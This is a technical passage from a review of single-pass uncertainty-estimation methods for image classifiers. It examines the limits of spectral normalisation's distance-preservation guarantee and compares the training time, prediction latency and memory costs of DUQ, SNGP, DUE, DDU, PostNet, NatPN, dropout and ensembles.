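This is a weak test of the full bi-Lipschitz constraint. The network had three plain hidden layers of 100 units, and Postels and colleagues mention no residual connections. Without them, spectral normalisation limits distances only from above.

### Why the guarantee does not cover the published models

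The lower distance limit for a residual block, 1 − c, rules out collapse only if c is below 1. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set c to 3 for DUE because it was the lowest value that kept good accuracy. This gives a lower limit of −2, which has no effect because distances cannot be negative. For example, a coefficient of 3 allows the correction g(x) = −x, which makes the block's output x + g(x) zero for every input.

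Postels and colleagues also chose coefficients far above 1. Based on validation loss on CIFAR-10, they selected 7 for SNGP and DDU and 9 for DUE.

Downsampling breaks the guarantee even when c is below 1. In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, Smith and colleagues prove that no function into fewer dimensions, linear or not, can be bi-Lipschitz, and they describe how to construct a counterexample. DUE's Wide ResNet maps the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 640 features, so at any image there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which a small step of length ε changes the features only by an amount proportional to ε². After n such steps that do not cancel out, the image has moved by roughly nε and the features by roughly nε². With 1,000 steps of length 0.001, these distances are about 1 and 0.001.

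A third problem is that the constraint is meant to preserve distances between pixel values, which can be a poor measure of how much an image's content has changed. Suppose a greyscale image has 32 by 32 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image by √(1,024 × 0.01) = 3.2. Replacing a small object, which changes 25 pixels by 0.5 each, moves it by only √(25 × 0.25) = 2.5. A network that preserved these distances exactly would treat the brighter image as less familiar than the one with a new object. Postels and colleagues suggest that this mismatch is why stronger distance constraints did not reliably improve uncertainty.

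Some newer papers do not claim a lower limit on distances. For example, *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) adds a spectrally normalised output module to a vision transformer. The normalisation limits only how far this module can stretch distances, so it cannot restore differences the transformer has discarded.

### The low-frequency defence

Smith and colleagues argue that constrained networks work well despite these gaps because a residual network can preserve differences in the coarse structure of images even though it loses fine detail.

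A downsampling layer that halves the resolution is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by deleting every second row and column. The deletion can destroy fine patterns, such as stripes one pixel wide, but broad light and dark areas survive. Coarse differences between two images therefore remain if the residual blocks also preserve them.

Inside a block, a ReLU can turn coarse content into fine content because it sets parts of the image to zero, whereas convolutions and batch normalisation cannot. Smith and colleagues prove that if the difference between two images is mainly coarse, a ReLU does not increase its coarse part. With c below 1, the learned correction then shrinks coarse differences, so adding it to the input cannot cancel them completely.

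In tests on trained Wide ResNets, the condition that coarse content dominates held for 66% of CIFAR-10 inputs, and in some blocks for fewer than 20%. The argument's conclusion was much more robust. The tests found no violations of it on CIFAR-10 with any coefficient from 0.9 to 9, or without spectral normalisation. The theory may therefore explain why residual networks keep useful distances, but these tests do not show that normalisation helps preserve them.

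Deliberate searches found counterexamples. With a normalisation coefficient of 0.9, the search moved CIFAR-10 images by 4.47 units while their features moved by only 0.89. With a coefficient of 6, the features moved by 0.71, so tighter normalisation helped a little. When the search could make only coarse changes, the features moved even less, by 0.63 and 0.50 respectively, although the theory predicts that coarse changes are the hardest to make without moving the features. Filtering out fine detail after every block prevented these coarse counterexamples but greatly reduced accuracy.

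The same paper reports how the coefficient affected OOD detection by models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Coefficient | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.5% | 0.935 ± 0.028 | 0.869 ± 0.008 |
| 3 | 95.8% | 0.941 ± 0.007 | 0.897 ± 0.006 |
| 6 | 95.5% | 0.930 ± 0.025 | 0.892 ± 0.005 |
| No normalisation | 95.5% | 0.956 ± 0.016 | 0.902 ± 0.006 |

The network without normalisation had the highest mean AUROC on both OOD sets. Its lead on SVHN is within the variation between runs, as is its lead over a coefficient of 3 on CIFAR-100. But with a coefficient of 0.9, the only one in the table that satisfies the theorem's condition on c, the network did clearly worse on CIFAR-100, scoring 0.033 lower. These results agree with the later SNGP ablation, where normalisation made no difference on CIFAR-10. They suggest that residual image networks don't generally need spectral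 normalisation, though it may still help on other data, as it did in SNGP's language task.

### Choosing an earlier layer instead

A developer can also avoid the constraint by reading features from an earlier layer, as in the Dirty-MNIST test. To choose the layer without OOD data, the procedure in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* computes two quantities for each one:

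- the variance of the features within classes, divided by their total variance;
- the accuracy of a classifier that assigns each validation example to the nearest class mean.

The ratio of within-class variance to total variance falls towards zero as the examples of each class converge on a single point. The procedure picks the layer with the highest accuracy among those where this ratio is above 0.2. Suppose a layer has one feature and two equally common classes, with means −2 and 2. If the variance within each class is 1, the total variance is 5 and the ratio is exactly 0.2. If the within-class variance shrinks to 0.1, the ratio is about 0.02 and the procedure rejects the layer.

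The developer can compress the chosen layer's features and then fit a Gaussian process or a density to them without retraining the network. The paper reports that this approach detected OOD inputs at least as well as single-pass methods that require special training.

The ratio is only an indirect sign of collapse because it measures variation among training examples, not where the layer maps unfamiliar inputs. A layer that keeps x₁ and discards x₂, as in the earlier example, can still pass the test if x₁ varies enough within each class.

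## Latency, memory and training cost compared

Single-pass methods predict almost as fast as an ordinary softmax network, but some take much longer to train or need much more memory. DUQ takes about as long to train as an ensemble of five networks. With 1,000 classes, DDU's covariance matrices can need over 30 times as much memory as such an ensemble.

In these papers, "runtime" can mean training time or prediction time. Developers train each model once, but slow prediction delays every answer. The model must also fit in the device's memory. The table shows what each method adds to a softmax network.

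| Method | During training | After training | At each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Gradient penalty, centroid updates | Nothing | One matrix product and one distance per class |
| SNGP | Spectral normalisation, random features | Covariance, summed during the last pass through the data | Random features, variance, corrected softmax |
| DUE | Spectral normalisation, Gaussian process | Nothing | Kernel values at the inducing points, 32 samples |
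| DDU | Spectral normalisation | One pass through the data to fit the Gaussians | One density per class |
| PostNet | One flow per class | Nothing | One flow per class |
| NatPN | One flow | Further training of the flow alone | One flow |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Random masks | Nothing | Several forward passes |
| Ensemble | Several networks | Nothing | One forward pass per network |

Spectral normalisation adds nothing at prediction time, because the program can save the normalised weights when training ends.

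### Training time

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a softmax ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in 21 seconds per epoch on a GTX 1080 Ti GPU. DUQ took 103 seconds per epoch, or 27 without its gradient penalty. Over the experiment's 75 epochs, training takes about 2 hours 9 minutes for DUQ and 26 minutes for the softmax network. An ensemble of five softmax networks would take 105 seconds per epoch, so DUQ trains only slightly faster than the ensemble.

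DUE's overhead was much smaller. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured 1 minute 47 seconds per epoch for DUE with 10 inducing points and a Wide ResNet on the same type of card, 3.9% more than the 1 minute 43 seconds for softmax. The DUE paper also lists relative runtimes: 1 for softmax, SNGP and DUE, 2 for SV-DKL, 3.5 for DUQ and 5 for an ensemble. The accompanying text uses these figures to compare training times, so they are not evidence about latency.

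Postels and colleagues timed both stages on a V100, a faster data-centre card, using CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50.

| Method | Training, ms per image | Prediction, ms per image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 1.13 | 5.17 |
| DUQ | 3.68 | 0.35 |
| SNGP | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| DUE | 2.26 | 0.49 |
| DDU | 2.26 | 0.49 |
| MIR | 1.34 | 0.55 |

The rows for DUE and DDU are identical although their output stages are quite different, and the DUE row cites the DDU paper. One of the rows may be a copying error.

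SNGP took more than twice as long to train as softmax here, while the DUE paper reports no difference. In theory, spectral normalisation should add little computation. Postels and colleagues estimate that it adds about as much as one extra image per batch, which is less than 1% for a batch of 128. But power iteration consists of many small operations in every layer, which graphics cards handle inefficiently. The overhead therefore depends on the software, and it is a smaller share of the total in a network with more computation per layer, such as a Wide ResNet. Timing the implementation to be used is more reliable than relying on either figure.

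The 3.2-fold increase in DUQ's training time is also odd, because Postels and colleagues selected a penalty weight of zero for DUQ. The increase suggests that the program computed the penalty anyway.

The PostNet and NatPN papers give no training times. The compute a flow needs does not depend on the size of the feature extractor, so it should be a small share of the total when the extractor is large. NatPN also trains its flow alone before and after joint training, which adds passes through the data.

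### Time per prediction

At test time on the GTX 1080 Ti, DUQ was 25% slower than softmax and about four times faster than an ensemble of five. On the V100, it was as fast as softmax. Arithmetic alone cannot explain the 25% slowdown, because DUQ's ten class matrices need 2.6 million multiplications per image, while a single 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels needs 38 million at CIFAR's resolution. The extra time probably goes into starting more operations and moving data. Postels and colleagues also list only 100 features for their CIFAR-10 models, compared with 512 in the original, so their class matrices would have been smaller.

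The same settings may understate the overheads of the original SNGP and DDU designs, measured here at 22% and 36%. The appendix lists 10 hidden dimensions for SNGP's Gaussian process, whereas the original used 1,024 random features. DDU's covariances are about 40 times smaller with 100 features than with 640.

Charpentier and colleagues timed the flow-based methods on a GTX 1080 Ti with batches of 4,096 CIFAR-10 images. Their prior network has no flow, so it can stand in for an ordinary network.

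| Method | Time per batch |
|---|---|
| Prior network | 61.8 ms |
| NatPN | 75.6 ms |
| PostNet | 88.6 ms |
| Ensemble of five | 361.6 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, five passes | 407.9 ms |

NatPN's single flow added 14 ms and PostNet's ten flows added 27 ms. In depth estimation from photographs, which used a larger network, NatPN was only 6% slower than evidential regression, which has no flow.

With many classes, PostNet's flows need a lot of computation but little storage. Charpentier and colleagues give 80 parameters per class, so the flows for 1,000 classes would need only 80,000. But each image must pass through the six layers of every class's flow in order, which takes 6,000 layer evaluations for 1,000 classes. NatPN's number of layer evaluations does not change with the number of classes. A straight line through the two measurements gives about 1.4 extra seconds per batch for 1,000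 flows, though this is a rough estimate because the two methods may have used different types of flow.

NatPN processes a batch of 4,096 images in 75.6 ms, which averages 0.018 ms per image. Batch timings measure throughput, the number of images processed per second. Each image still waits the full 75.6 ms for its result, and a camera that supplies 30 images per second would need over two minutes to fill the batch. A system that must respond to each image as it arrives needs a separate test with a batch of one.

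### Memory

With C classes and d features, DDU's covariance matrices contain C × d² numbers. For ten classes and 640 features, as in a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, that is 4.1 million numbers, or 16 MB at 32 bits each. For a thousand classes and 2,048 features, as in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it is 4.2 billion numbers, or about 17 GB. The ResNet-50's 25.5 million weights take up 0.1 GB, and five such networks take up 0.5 GB.

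A covariance matrix is symmetric, so a program can store just over half of it and reduce the 17 GB to 8.4 GB. Prediction is still slower, because evaluating the 1,000 densities takes about 2.1 billion multiplications per image, roughly half as many as the ResNet-50 needs. Reading the full 17 GB at the V100's peak rate of 900 GB per second takes 19 ms, but the program can do this once for a whole batch of images.

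There are several ways to shrink the matrices.

| Covariance for 1,000 classes and 2,048 features | Numbers stored | Memory at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Separate full matrices | 4.2 billion | 17 GB |
| Separate matrices of rank 32, plus one variance per class | 66 million | 0.26 GB |
| One shared full matrix | 4.2 million | 17 MB |
| Features reduced to 32 dimensions, then separate full matrices | 1.1 million | 4.4 MB |

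A shared covariance matrix is also estimated from the training images of all classes, which helps when each class has fewer images than features. But it ignores differences in spread between classes. If two equally common classes have variances of 0.25 and 4 along one feature, the shared variance is 2.1. A point 2 units from the mean of the tighter class is then 4 standard deviations away using that class's own variance but only 1.4 using the shared variance, so DDU would treat a very unusual input as familiar.

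A low-rank covariance describes each class's 32 most variable directions separately and gives all the others the same variance. This keeps some differences between classes, but it can miss an input that is unusual in a direction where the class hardly varies.

Reducing the feature dimensions first is more drastic. For the MIR models in their segmentation tests, Postels and colleagues used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance, to cut the features from 1,024 dimensions to 32. Changes in the 992 discarded directions then have no effect on the density, even if the feature extractor preserved them.

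The other methods can also need a lot of memory when there are many classes. With 2,048 features and centroids of length 512, DUQ's matrices for 1,000 classes contain 1.05 billion weights, or 4.2 GB. During training, the program must also store a gradient for each weight, and often a momentum value too. With both, the total is 12.6 GB, plus the memory needed for the gradient penalty.

SNGP's covariance has 1,024 × 1,024 entries per class, which also comes to 1.05 billion for 1,000 classes. Sharing one matrix between the classes would reduce this to 1.05 million.

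DUE stores the inducing points, plus a mean vector and a covariance matrix for each class. With ten points, ten classes and 640 features, that is 7,500 numbers, about as many as in a softmax layer. If the number of points grows in proportion to the number of classes, the storage for the covariances grows with the cube of the number of classes. With 1,000 points and 1,000 classes, the covariances alone would need 1 billion numbers.

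### Running an ensemble in parallel

An ensemble can match a single-pass method's latency if each member runs on its own card. The ensemble in the NatPN paper would take about 72 ms per batch on five cards, plus the time to send the images and collect the predictions, while NatPN takes 76 ms on one card. This comparison assumes that all five cards are free when the images arrive, and the user still has to wait for the slowest member.

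Running the ensemble members in parallel does not reduce the total computation. The ensemble occupies five cards for 72 ms each, or 362 ms of card time, so it processes about a fifth as many images per card as NatPN. Running the members at once on a single card gains little unless one network leaves much of the card idle, which can happen with a batch of one, but a batch of 4,096 usually keeps the card busy.

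The ensemble's members can also be trained in parallel. The DUQ paper's ensemble could train in about 21 seconds per epoch on five GPUs, while DUQ takes 103 seconds on one. A team with spare GPUs would therefore finish training the ensemble sooner, using about the same total compute.

### Costs by method

The final table gives times as multiples of a softmax network's, except that prediction times for PostNet, NatPN, the ensemble and five-pass dropout are multiples of the prior network's. The ensemble's training time is based on the assumption that it takes five times the work of training one network. The storage figures are calculated using centroids of length 512 for DUQ, separate covariances for SNGP and DDU, and one inducing point per class for DUE. The ensemble's storage figures are for four additional networks, either Wide-ResNet-28-10s, with about 36.5 million weights each, or ResNet-50s.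 A dash means no measurement was found.

| Method | Prediction time | Training time | Extra numbers, 10 classes and 640 features | Extra numbers, 1,000 classes and 2,048 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 1.0 to 1.25 | 3.2 to 4.9 | 3.3 million | 1.05 billion |
| SNGP | 1.2 | 1.0 to 2.2 | 10.5 million | 1.05 billion |
| DUE | 1.4 (doubtful) | 1.04 to 2.0 (upper figure doubtful) | 7,500 | 1.0 billion |
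| DDU | 1.4 (doubtful) | 2.0 (doubtful) | 4.1 million | 4.2 billion |
| PostNet, six-dimensional features | 1.4 | – | 800 | 80,000 |
| NatPN | 1.2 | – | One flow; – | One flow; – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6.6 (five passes), 14 (ten) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble of five | 5.8 on one card | 5 | 146 million | 102 million |
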